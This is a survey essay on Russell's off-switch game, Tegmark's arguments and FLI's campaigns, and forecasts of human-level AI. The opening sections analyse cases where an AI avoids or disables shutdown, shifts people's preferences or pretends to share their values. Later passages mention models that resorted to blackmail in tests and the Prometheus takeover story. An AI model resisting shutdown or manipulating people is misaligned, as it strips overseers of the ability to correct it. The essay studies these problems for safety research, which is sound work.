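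A machine should sometimes not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also consider a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For example, if she stops the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 12% of the time, deferring to her in the 60% case is still worth about 3.4.

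*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Hutter co-wrote, extended the results to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. It found that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

Making the robot permanently unsure of what people want might keep it in the first row, but a robot that ignores good evidence about their wishes will often choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss in performance grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, so oversight may reduce performance more as machines take on more complicated work.

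### When the machine's model is wrong

In "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2018), Ryan Carey challenged the assumption that the robot assigns some probability to the true reward function. The robot listens to the human because it thinks she may know something it does not. If programmers have made an error in its list of possible reward functions, it can lose this reason to listen.

In the factory example, suppose that the programmers give the machine a thousand possible objectives to choose among, but forget the river in all of them. Taking more water is then good under every objective the machine can consider. When the owners press the off switch, the machine can only conclude that they have made a mistake, and it may carry on. Russell criticizes the standard model because people cannot list everything they care about, and the same criticism applies to his remedy, because they may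 also omit something important from every possible objective they give the machine.

In his Edge essay, Russell had proposed giving machines "very broad priors", which assign some probability to a very wide range of possible human values. This reduces the danger, although nobody can check that the range is wide enough. Carey preferred designs in which the machine obeys a shutdown command as long as one small, carefully verified part works properly. Such designs would need fewer things to go right, but Carey also found problems with simple versions.

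Yudkowsky and others raised a related problem on the website Arbital, under the name "fully updated deference". Suppose a machine has watched people for so long that it can predict their every reaction. It may still be uncertain what is good for them, because they don't know either. It then learns nothing new when they press the switch, and has no more reason to obey than if lightning controlled the switch. So the machine must be uncertain, and the human must also know something that the machine can't find out another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised a version of this limit, in which a machine with other sources of information may first disable the switch, then learn what it needs to and decide for itself.

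One reply is that a machine that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs an off switch. This is true, but nobody could tell it apart from a machine that is equally confident but wrong. A better reply is that the machine need never finish learning. Russell stresses that people's preferences change with experience, so a machine that knew them perfectly in 2022 would still have things to learn in 2035. But changeable preferences also give the machine an incentive to gradually change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

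Differences in knowledge cause trouble even with a rational human. Suppose the robot has evidence that the action in the example is certainly worth +10, but cannot explain it to the human. If she judges only by what she knows, she expects −2 and presses the switch, so a robot acting in her interest has a reason to stop her. Russell and several colleagues studied such cases in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that the best policy for a machine sometimes includes avoiding shutdown. A superintelligence would know many things it could not explain to people, so this version of the game may matter most.

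### Whose preferences

The off-switch game has only one human. With two people, an action might be worth +10 to one and −6 to the other. A machine given both exact values would still have to decide whether to act, and it could not defer to both people if only one wanted to press the switch.

In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell answers critics who asked what gave scientists like him the right to decide how machines encode human values. He said they had misunderstood the word "value", which in economics and AI means roughly how desirable something is. He summarized what he wanted from machines as "give me the right pizza and don't accidentally destroy the human race". He therefore chose to talk about preferences instead. On this view, a machine can learn what each person wants, so it does not need one approved set of values.

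This answers the charge that he wanted to impose his own morality, but not the question of how to combine billions of people's preferences. Adding them up is one possible rule, and choosing it is a moral decision. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a household robot that cares equally about everyone. It tells its hungry owner to make her own dinner because people in South Sudan need its help more. Nobody would buy such a robot, but one that cares only about its owner might rob the neighbours for her. In *If We Succeed*, Russell lists other difficulties, such as people who enjoy others' suffering or who mainly want to have more than somebody else. He regards all of these as open research problems.

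Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what people want. A machine that watches someone lose at chess, and assumes that the player is perfectly rational, will infer that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this, it needs an accurate account of how human thinking goes wrong, but a mistake and an unusual preference can produce the same move. Yudkowsky tried to address this in the 2000s by asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster but, as Burden and colleagues note, he left open how much people would have to agree for this to work. Russell's approach stays closer to what people choose, so it is easier to test, but it also inherits more of their errors.

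### Language models and Russell's later views

The fourth edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence* adopted Russell's proposal. Pearson, the publisher, explains on its page for the edition that the book's basic definition of AI no longer assumes a fixed and known objective.

Industry adopted only part of Russell's approach. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a formula. A person compared about 900 pairs of short clips, picking the better one each time, and a second program learned to predict these choices. The robot then practised until it scored well with that program. Companies later used the same method to turn language models into helpful assistants. The method agrees with Russell's third principle because the objective comes from human behaviour.

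The second principle fared worse. For Russell, the main difference between the two approaches is that in his, the machine keeps receiving information about people's preferences while it runs. In this kind of training, most of that information arrives before release, and the program that predicts people's choices serves as a fixed objective, so this is still the standard model, with a learned objective instead of a written one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", found the problem that Russell's argument predicts. They used one large model to stand in for human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised language models against an imitation, its scores kept rising, but the scores from the stand-in judge rose at first and then fell.

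A released model learns about its users during a conversation, and it often asks what they mean. But its developers have not given it explicit probabilities for what a user might want, so the off-switch theorem does not apply to it. The models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests had all gone through this general kind of training.

Russell has also objected to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate human writing. People write to persuade, to sell or to win an argument, so a model that imitates them well may acquire such goals and pursue them for itself instead of helping people achieve theirs.

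Russell's remedy suited systems built on logic and probability, in which a designer can state what the machine knows and how sure it is. In 2022 he thought the field would probably turn back towards such systems from pure deep learning over the next decade. He called it "overly optimistic" to think that more data and computing power would be enough for general-purpose AI. By December 2026 the leading systems were still large neural networks, and they had become far more capable than he expected. Nobody has shown how to give such a network the kind of uncertainty that his theorems require.

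Russell later turned more to regulation. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He said this was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures from companies that themselves admit a significant chance of human extinction. At an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told the news agency AFP that governments were letting these companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. He thought the heads of the companies understood the danger but could not stop alone, because their investors would replace them.

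## Tegmark's physical view of intelligence and the campaign for safety research

Russell signed or helped to write most of the public letters about AI that Max Tegmark organised. Tegmark, who had made his name as a cosmologist, argued from physics that machines could match human intelligence. But he had more influence as an organiser, because he persuaded leading AI researchers to say publicly that safety research was worth doing. Between 2015 and 2025 he went from asking for research to asking for a ban on superintelligence.

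### Why physics allows intelligent machines

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition but does not require breadth, so a chess program has narrow intelligence. Tegmark did not turn the definition into a formula, and he thought it made no sense to rank minds by a single number. The definition does not specify what an intelligent thing is made of.

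In *Substrate-Independence*, Tegmark (2017) argues that the material a computer is made of hardly matters, and he compares computation to a sound wave. To calculate how a sound fades with distance or bends through a doorway, physicists need to know only one thing about the air, the speed of the wave. Turing proved that many different computers are "universal", meaning that each can carry out any computation the others can. The same program can run on transistors or optical circuits, so engineers have been able to keep replacing the parts of computers without changing the software. Tegmark estimates that computing has become 10^18 times cheaper since his grandmothers were born, which is about 60 halvings of the price, or one every two years for 120 years.

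If intelligence is a way of processing information, it does not require flesh, blood or carbon. Penrose would reject that premise, since he thought the brain did something no ordinary computer could do. Tegmark and three other scientists had already made a similar argument in an article for The Independent, *Stephen Hawking* (2014), writing that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" to perform more advanced computations than a brain does. Like Chalmers's reply to Penrose, their argument does not depend on the machine being an ordinary computer. A brain is itself an arrangement of particles, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best one possible.

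This is a good argument that human-level machines are possible, but it doesn't show when they will arrive. Knowing that physics allows nuclear fusion power stations has never helped anyone predict when they will open. Turing's proof also assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real machine has.

The argument also does not favour any particular method. Tegmark suspected that simpler designs than the brain exist, because evolution had to find one that could assemble, repair and reproduce itself on very little energy. But he admitted in 2017 that nobody understood intelligence well enough to build a machine with all human abilities.

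Tegmark also suggested that consciousness is how information feels when being processed in certain complex ways. Consciousness, like intelligence, would then not depend on the material that does the processing, though he accepted that nobody knew which kinds of processing produce it. His argument about intelligence does not depend on this suggestion about consciousness.

### Three stages of life

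The book's title comes from a classification of living things. In an excerpt published in Scientific American as *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, Tegmark defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. He calls a living thing's body its hardware and calls its knowledge and ways of responding its software.

| Stage | Hardware | Software | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
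| Life 1.0 | Evolves | Evolves | Bacteria |
| Life 2.0 | Evolves | Largely designed, through learning | Humans |
| Life 3.0 | Designed | Designed | None yet |

Some bacteria swim towards sugar by changing direction whenever there is less sugar than a few seconds ago. They never learn this rule, because it is in their DNA. Humans have to learn most of what they know after birth. By Tegmark's estimate, the connections in a human brain can store about 100 terabytes of information, roughly 100,000 times as much as human DNA. No baby could be born speaking perfect English, because its DNA has no room for the instructions.

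The boundaries are not sharp. Tegmark suggests that mice could count as Life 1.1, since they learn a little, and people with pacemakers as Life 2.1. The physicist Keating (2018) objected in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* that a thermostat would qualify as alive because it processes information. It would not, because it cannot copy itself, though a computer virus is a harder case because it can.

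In *Prometheus Wired*, Impett raises the more serious objection that Tegmark treats the brain as formally equivalent to a modern computer, in which hardware and software are completely separate. The brain has no such separation, because learning physically changes the connections between its cells. This makes the three stages look less natural, but it does not show that intelligent machines are impossible, since a computer can simulate changing connections.

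### The Omega Team

*Life 3.0* opens with a story in which the Omega Team, a secret group inside a company, builds an AI called Prometheus and trains it to excel at one task, programming AI systems. They start it at nine on a Friday morning. By ten it has redesigned itself once, and by nightfall version 10.0 is doing online piecework, doubling the team's money every eight hours until it makes about a million dollars a day. It then produces animated films, which bring in more than $100 million a day within three months. Over the following years the team uses its inventions, news channels and chosen politicians to replace national governments with a private alliance.

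The Omegas never let Prometheus connect to the internet, and they stay in control of it through the end of the story. They use it to take over the world. The story is therefore more about what a few people could do with a machine that obeys them than about a machine with the wrong goals.

Robin Hanson, the economist who had also criticised Chalmers and Hutter, reviewed the book in *Tegmark’s Book of Foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion). He noted that, despite its title, the book says little about life redesigning its hardware and is mostly about software that quickly improves itself. He found the evidence for this thin, because Tegmark offered little more than his suspicions that simple, powerful designs for a mind existed and that a world of several superintelligences would probably end with one in charge. Hanson also noted that human students mostly learn particular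 skills and are bad at applying them elsewhere, whereas Prometheus first becomes generally clever and then learns any skill from modest data.

Tegmark did not present the story as a forecast. He also discussed slower changes with many competing powers, and wrote that it was wise to admit "how little we know". AI in 2026 looks more like Hanson's world in some respects, because several companies have built systems of similar ability and each needed enormous amounts of data and hardware. But those systems are much better at general learning than Hanson's comparison with students suggests.

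Hanson also doubted that AI needed unusual precautions. Tegmark had argued that people could learn about fire by making mistakes, but that a technology can become so powerful that a single accident outweighs all its benefits. This is why society spends more on nuclear reactor safety than on mousetrap safety. Hanson replied that excessive caution had arguably killed nuclear power. That is a fair warning about the harm precautions can do, but Tegmark was worried about an accident that would damage most of the world, unlike one at a reactor.

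### Who is in charge afterwards

Tegmark described twelve possible outcomes, which Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In three, nobody builds a superintelligence, because a surveillance state bans the research, people return to a pre-technological life, or humanity destroys itself first. The others differ mainly in who has power and what is left for humans.

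In the "enslaved god" outcome, people confine a superintelligence and use its inventions. Only some people control it, and the results depend on who they are. Tegmark thought such a world might be short-lived if rival groups each had a machine, since whichever group believed its own was stronger would be tempted to strike first. In the "benevolent dictator" outcome, the AI openly runs society and enforces strict rules. Most people are glad that it does and may live very well, but they cannot vote it out.

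The "descendants" outcome gives humans the least. Machines replace humanity, but so gently that the last generations regard them as worthy children. Tegmark found this remarkably similar to conquest, where the machines get rid of everyone, because humanity ends in both cases and only the treatment of the last people differs. He also asked how those people could know that the machines really shared their values and weren't just pretending to. Hanson replied that his own children had given him no such guarantee. But children inherit much of their nature from their parents, and somebody would have to work out how to give machines anything similar.

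### The 2014 article and a new institute

Tegmark's campaign began before the book. He co-wrote the article in The Independent with Stephen Hawking, Russell and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics. Of the four, only Russell worked mainly on AI. The article appeared in May 2014, soon after the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would hardly reply that they would leave the lights on, but this was more or less how they were treating AI.

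Despite the tone, they asked for little. They complained that almost nobody outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the subject, and invited readers to ask themselves what they could do. They did not propose a law or a pause, or estimate when such machines would arrive. Moss (2014), announcing the article for Cambridge's philosophers, described it as a call for more research.

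One of the institutes they named was FLI, which Tegmark had founded that year with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others. Volunteers ran it at first, but it now has more than 35 full-time staff. It describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, although Yudkowsky's institute is fourteen years older.

### Puerto Rico and the 2015 letter

FLI held its first large conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) describes it as a private meeting of AI leaders and researchers from other fields that Tallinn paid for. The participants produced research priorities and an open letter.

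The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was much milder than the article. It did not mention superintelligence, human-level AI or extinction, and referred to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls". The signatories agreed that AI was making steady progress, that its effects on society would probably grow, and that researchers should work on making it beneficial as well as more capable, an aim they summed up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

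Part of the letter closely follows the newspaper article. Both note that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and that nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies that intelligence. The article warns almost immediately afterwards that AI might be the last event in human history, whereas the letter's next paragraph is about the AAAI's panel of 2008–09. The letter also drops war from the article's list of things AI might help to eradicate, leaving disease and poverty.

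This caution allowed people who disagreed about nearly everything else to sign. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported just over 70 signatories among AI scientists and safety researchers on 11 January, including all three founders of DeepMind. FLI's total later passed 11,000. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed, but so did Toby Walsh, who published *The Singularity May Never Be Near* the following year, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone thought safety research respectable, but it barely indicates whether they expected a superintelligence.

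FLI's list of prominent signatories begins with ten AI researchers and company founders, and Hawking and Elon Musk come much further down. The same ten people were named on the letter when the AAAI's magazine printed it that December as *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). They included Thomas Dietterich, then the society's president, but not Tegmark, although FLI's version lists him as the contact for questions.

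### The research priorities

The letter came with a longer document, which the magazine published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) start with near-term problems such as unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons. They write that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly deaths on American roads, manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the lives saved.

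They divide the technical work into four parts:

- Verification: did the engineers build the system right?
- Validity: did they build the right system?
- Security: can an outsider manipulate it?
- Control: if they built it wrong, can they still fix it?

The difference between the first two matters most for Russell's worry about objectives. A verification proof shows that a system's behaviour will meet certain requirements if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Even with a correct proof, the system can be harmful if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible could keep emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. No proof can rule out this kind of mistake unless someone first formally defines "beneficial".

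A second part of the paper applies the same four headings to machines that surpass people at most mental tasks. Russell and his co-authors do not say how likely such machines are. They argue, as Russell had in 2014, that the probability only has to be more than negligible to justify research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. The comparison works for the modest sums they had in mind, but it would not justify an expensive restriction, for which the size of the probability would matter a great deal.

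"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" raises its most controversial subjects indirectly. It introduces the loss of human control over AI systems and their pursuit of resources with "It has been argued", and discusses an intelligence explosion mainly by quoting the AAAI panel and Stanford's hundred-year study. Some people still called the agenda "anti-AI", a description the paper strongly disputes.

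Pueyo criticised research on superintelligence for treating the danger as a technical problem when it was also political. He asked what would happen if engineers solved the technical part and every superintelligence did exactly what its company needed. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster, so competition would favour those that paid as little as possible in wages, taxes and dividends. Eventually firms with no human owners would outgrow the rest, and even the rich would lose. Pueyo assumes a world with almost no legal limits on business, so this is not a forecast. But it shows that whether a machine that does what "we" want is good depends on who "we" are. The 2015 paper does recommend research on inequality and a basic income, though not on who should own such machines.

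### Musk's money and the first grants

On 15 January 2015 Musk gave FLI $10 million to fund the kind of research the letter recommended. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots quotes him as saying he signed because "AI safety is important". In July FLI awarded about $7 million, including about $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy, to 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a research centre on AI strategy led by Bostrom. Russell received funding to study how machines can learn what people value.

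These sums were small by industry standards but large for a subject that had depended on a few donors. Academics could now apply for money to study AI safety through a normal review process.

Some of the same people soon put far more into building AI. In December 2015 Musk and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. Ilya Sutskever, who had also signed the letter, became its research director. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of British newspapers, Nerlich (2023) finds that the press first mentioned OpenAI in an article about safety, and calls it ironic that OpenAI's chatbot later made experts' warnings much more urgent. FLI did not cause this move into building AI, but the idea that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous also gave people a reason to want to build it first, as the Omegas do in Tegmark's story.

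### The Asilomar principles

FLI's next large conference took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The participants voted on a list of proposed principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. More than a thousand AI researchers later signed them.

They agreed to much more than the signatories of 2015. Five of the principles are about the longer term. These include avoiding strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, on which experts disagree, and planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. They also include strict safety and control measures for systems that improve or copy themselves, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Under an earlier principle, developers should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety.

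Nearly everyone in the room would endorse a principle about existential risk, two years after the organisers had left the subject out. The 90% rule also explains why the principles contain no dates and do not say what counts as a strict measure, who should enforce it or what should happen to a company that ignores it. Because of these omissions, a laboratory could sign the principles without changing its practices.

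### From research to limits

FLI had already called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons in July 2015, six months after the Puerto Rico letter, in another letter that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed. The signatories argued that such weapons would become cheap and end up with terrorists and dictators. Hanson objected that this is true of most offensive weapons and that countries have seldom managed to ban any. At that time Tegmark wanted to limit a particular use of AI, not how capable it became.

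This changed in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model. FLI's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Russell, Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on shared safety rules. They asked whether society should risk losing control, but did not predict disaster.

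No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. Tegmark said in September that many executives privately wanted to stop but felt trapped by competition. A six-month pause might have achieved little even if every laboratory had joined, since nobody had shown that the safety problems could be solved in that time.

In May the Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Nerlich notes that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The statement mentions extinction, which the 2015 letter had avoided, but does not commit anyone to a particular action. This made it easier for the heads of AI companies to sign than a letter asking them to stop.

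FLI's October 2025 statement, which Russell signed, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed, about twelve times as many as signed the 2015 letter. The ban is narrower than the one in the pause letter, because companies could keep building useful AI tools, but it has no time limit. The home-insurance argument is no longer enough to justify the ban, which could delay cures and other benefits for decades. Anyone who supports it has to believe that the danger is substantial, or that developers should have to prove safety first.

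The statement does not say who would decide that scientists agree, or how governments would detect a secret project. One of the twelve outcomes in *Life 3.0*, which Tegmark named "1984", is a surveillance state that stops superintelligence by banning research. A less frightening model is the regulation of medicines, where a company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. FLI reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI, and that they preferred this kind of oversight to self-regulation by the industry, though FLI was campaigning for such rules at the time. Medicines are easier to regulate in one respect, because a drug does no harm while it sits in a laboratory, whereas a superintelligence might escape human control before anyone tried to sell it.

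### Tegmark's position in 2026

Tegmark still supports safety research. He, Russell and Bengio were on the planning committee of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international list of priorities for AI safety research. Its main headings, which include validation, verification and control, are much like those of ten years earlier, but it adds a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, keeps that section.

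But Tegmark no longer thinks that research and voluntary promises are enough. In February 2026, responding to an ultimatum from the US Department of War, he said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and asked lawmakers to set legal limits. The following month FLI published a declaration calling for AI that strengthens people's abilities instead of replacing them.

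He has also become less hopeful. In his 2018 review, Keating found Tegmark more optimistic than Hawking or Musk about living with superhuman machines. Keating interviewed him in October 2026, and InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026) reports that Tegmark now describes superintelligence as a new species, since it could retain its complexity and copy itself, which is how he defined life in 2017. In the book he invited readers to choose among twelve futures, several of them with machines in charge, but in the interview he asked why humans should agree to give up control at all.

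He argues that machines could harm people without hating them. Humans keep horses because they like them or find them useful, but destroy ants that get in the way. If robots wanted to cover California with data centres, they might try to demolish people's houses, treat anyone who resisted as an obstacle and describe their response as self-defence. Schmidhuber had also used ants as an example, but to argue the opposite.

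## When each expected human-level AI, and how the forecasts have fared

Tegmark called for a ban on superintelligence without saying when he expected anyone to be able to build it. Most of the six were reluctant to name a year, because their arguments for preparing did not depend on one. The dates they gave refer to different events, and some came without a probability. The table compares them with the much more precise forecast of Shane Legg, Hutter's co-author and a founder of DeepMind.

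| Who and when | Event | Date and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, 2010 | A machine at least as intelligent as an average human | Somewhat over 50% before 2100; a surprise if before about 2040 |
| Hutter, 2012 | A technological explosion that deserves the name "singularity" | "May" happen this century |
| Schmidhuber, 2011 | A machine at or below human level makes itself massively superhuman within hours or days | "High for the next few decades" |
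| Bostrom, in a postscript to a 1998 paper | Superintelligence | Under 50% by 2033 |
| Russell, 2015 and 2019 | Superintelligence | Probably in his children's lifetime; about 80 years |
| Tegmark, 2017 | Human-level AI | No date |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |

### Forecasts and refusals

In this table, only Chalmers and Legg say how likely human-level AI is by a given year. Hutter's "may" would also be consistent with a century without a singularity. He probably held a stronger view, since he wrote that he shared Chalmers's personal opinions on the subject, and Chalmers counted him among the enthusiasts.

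The blogger Alexander Kruel asked Schmidhuber how probable sudden self-improvement was, not when human-level AI would arrive, and Schmidhuber's reply contains no number. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he had noticed that the intervals between the turning points of history seem to halve each time, so that the turning points converge on about 2040. But he suspected that this pattern only reflected how people remember many recent events and few ancient ones. In 2017 he told *The Guardian* that machines would surpass humans by about 2050.

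Bostrom's "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) made a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century. In a later postscript, he explained that he had not meant to deny the case against, and put the probability by 2033 below 50% but still significant. When an interviewer for the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* asked how long people had before a machine became superintelligent, he answered "Nobody knows" and recommended spreading the probability over many years rather than picking one. Reading his *Superintelligence* as a prediction of imminent disaster is a mistake. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists generally did.

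In January 2015 Russell told a meeting in Davos, off the record, that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. The remark became public within hours, when a newspaper warned of "sociopathic" robots within a generation. In *Human Compatible* he estimated about eighty years and noted that this was more conservative than a typical AI researcher's estimate. He thought that several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing, including a real understanding of language.

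Tegmark refused to forecast, writing in *Life 3.0* that the leading experts disagree, "so we simply don't know". At the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference, some AI researchers guessed that human-level AI was hundreds of years away. At the 2017 conference, the median guess was 2047.

Legg's forecast has hardly changed. TIME reports that he traces his 50% estimate for 2028 back more than two decades, while a profile, Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, dates it to 2009. At the end of 2011 he also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, which came fairly close to this description, appeared in 2022, more than two years later than he expected.

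### How people arrived at the dates

The oldest method is to estimate how much computing a brain does and extend the trend in computer speed until machines match it. Hutter cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. He attributes the optimism of the time to a belief that a single computer would reach this level in 20 to 30 years, and that software would not lag far behind. Schmidhuber's figure for the brain was a few trillion instructions a second, roughly 300 to 3,000 times lower. If computers double in speed every 18 months, using his figure makes the date 13 to 18 years earlier.

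A bigger weakness is that the method gives a date for the hardware but not the software. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^16 operations a second in 2011, before Hutter's paper came out, and nobody knew how to make it think. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, but he later marked the essay obsolete. Chalmers distrusted such extrapolations because he considered software the main bottleneck. He was only partly right, since deep learning used old algorithms that began to work well once computers were fast enough.

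Other forecasts relied on brain emulation. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, partly because he thought whole-brain emulation would soon be possible. Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists found such dates too optimistic. In his 2012 reply he was also a little sceptical of a report by Sandberg and Bostrom which suggested that emulation might be possible within decades. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is not a working emulation. A forecast for emulation also covers only one route to human-level AI, and the leading companies took another.

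A third approach is to count the breakthroughs still missing. One reader of *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* guessed that human-level AI needed three to seven more innovations as fundamental as information theory, and that one arrives about every 25 years. Counting from 2011, that gives 2086 to 2186, but the reader gave a range of 2050 to 2150, with a 50% chance by the later date. Another reader objected that there was no reason to expect innovations at a constant rate, because the number of researchers was growing exponentially.

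The same reader also named a milestone that seemed "impossibly distant": a program that generates pictures of Manhattan streets realistic enough to fool people. Little more than a decade later, image generators could do this. The method fails in this way because people have to judge how hard unsolved problems are. Russell also thought in terms of missing breakthroughs, but he was wiser not to predict when they would come.

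### Müller and Bostrom's survey

If no forecasting method works well, one can ask experts. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine.

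The table gives median answers, except in the last column, which sums the average probabilities that the long-run effect on humanity would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

| Group | Responses | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years afterwards | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
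| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

The overall median of 2040 is less representative than it looks, because people from the general-intelligence conferences supplied 42% of the answers and the other three groups all had medians of 2048 or later. The mean was 2081, because a few respondents chose very distant years. Both averages exclude people who answered "never", as 28 did for the 90% question. The most-cited authors put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8%, compared with 18% for all respondents.

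People who thought the subject foolish may also have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more replies. These gave no sign that the other non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies are too few to tell.

In a 2006 poll at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of 123 participants thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years. The large difference from the 2013 results may partly reflect a change of opinion, but "every aspect of human intelligence" is also a much higher standard than "most human professions".

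Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge opinion, not to obtain well-founded predictions. The survey was useful for that purpose because it showed that expecting human-level AI this century was a normal view among the specialists who answered, which few outsiders knew.

### The record of earlier predictions and later surveys

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had already given reasons to distrust expert dates in "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012). They examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI since 1950 and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the prediction was made. A date about twenty years away is soon enough to interest an audience, but so far off that the speaker will rarely have to explain a mistake. Experts and non-experts gave much the same answers.

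People trying to build general intelligence may be biased in another way. One commenter on Schmidhuber's answers recalled a survey at an earlier general-intelligence conference in which the probabilities given for its arrival peaked within the next few decades and then dropped sharply. The commenter suspected that researchers believed their own approach would succeed within their careers and that, if it didn't, nobody else's would for a very long time.

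Katja Grace and colleagues ran larger surveys of researchers who had published at the main machine-learning conferences. Their definition was stricter, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. In 2023, AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, emailed about 18,500 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. Grace defends this rate in AI Impacts' *FAQ* as substantially better than is typical for such surveys.

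Respondents gave very different answers to what seems to be nearly the same question. In 2023, they forecast that full automation of every occupation would be feasible by 2116, 69 years later than their forecast for every task. But occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to the time it takes to put machines to use, which is unconvincing because the survey told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether employers would adopt it. It seems more likely that many respondents had no settled forecast and that the wording strongly influenced their answers.

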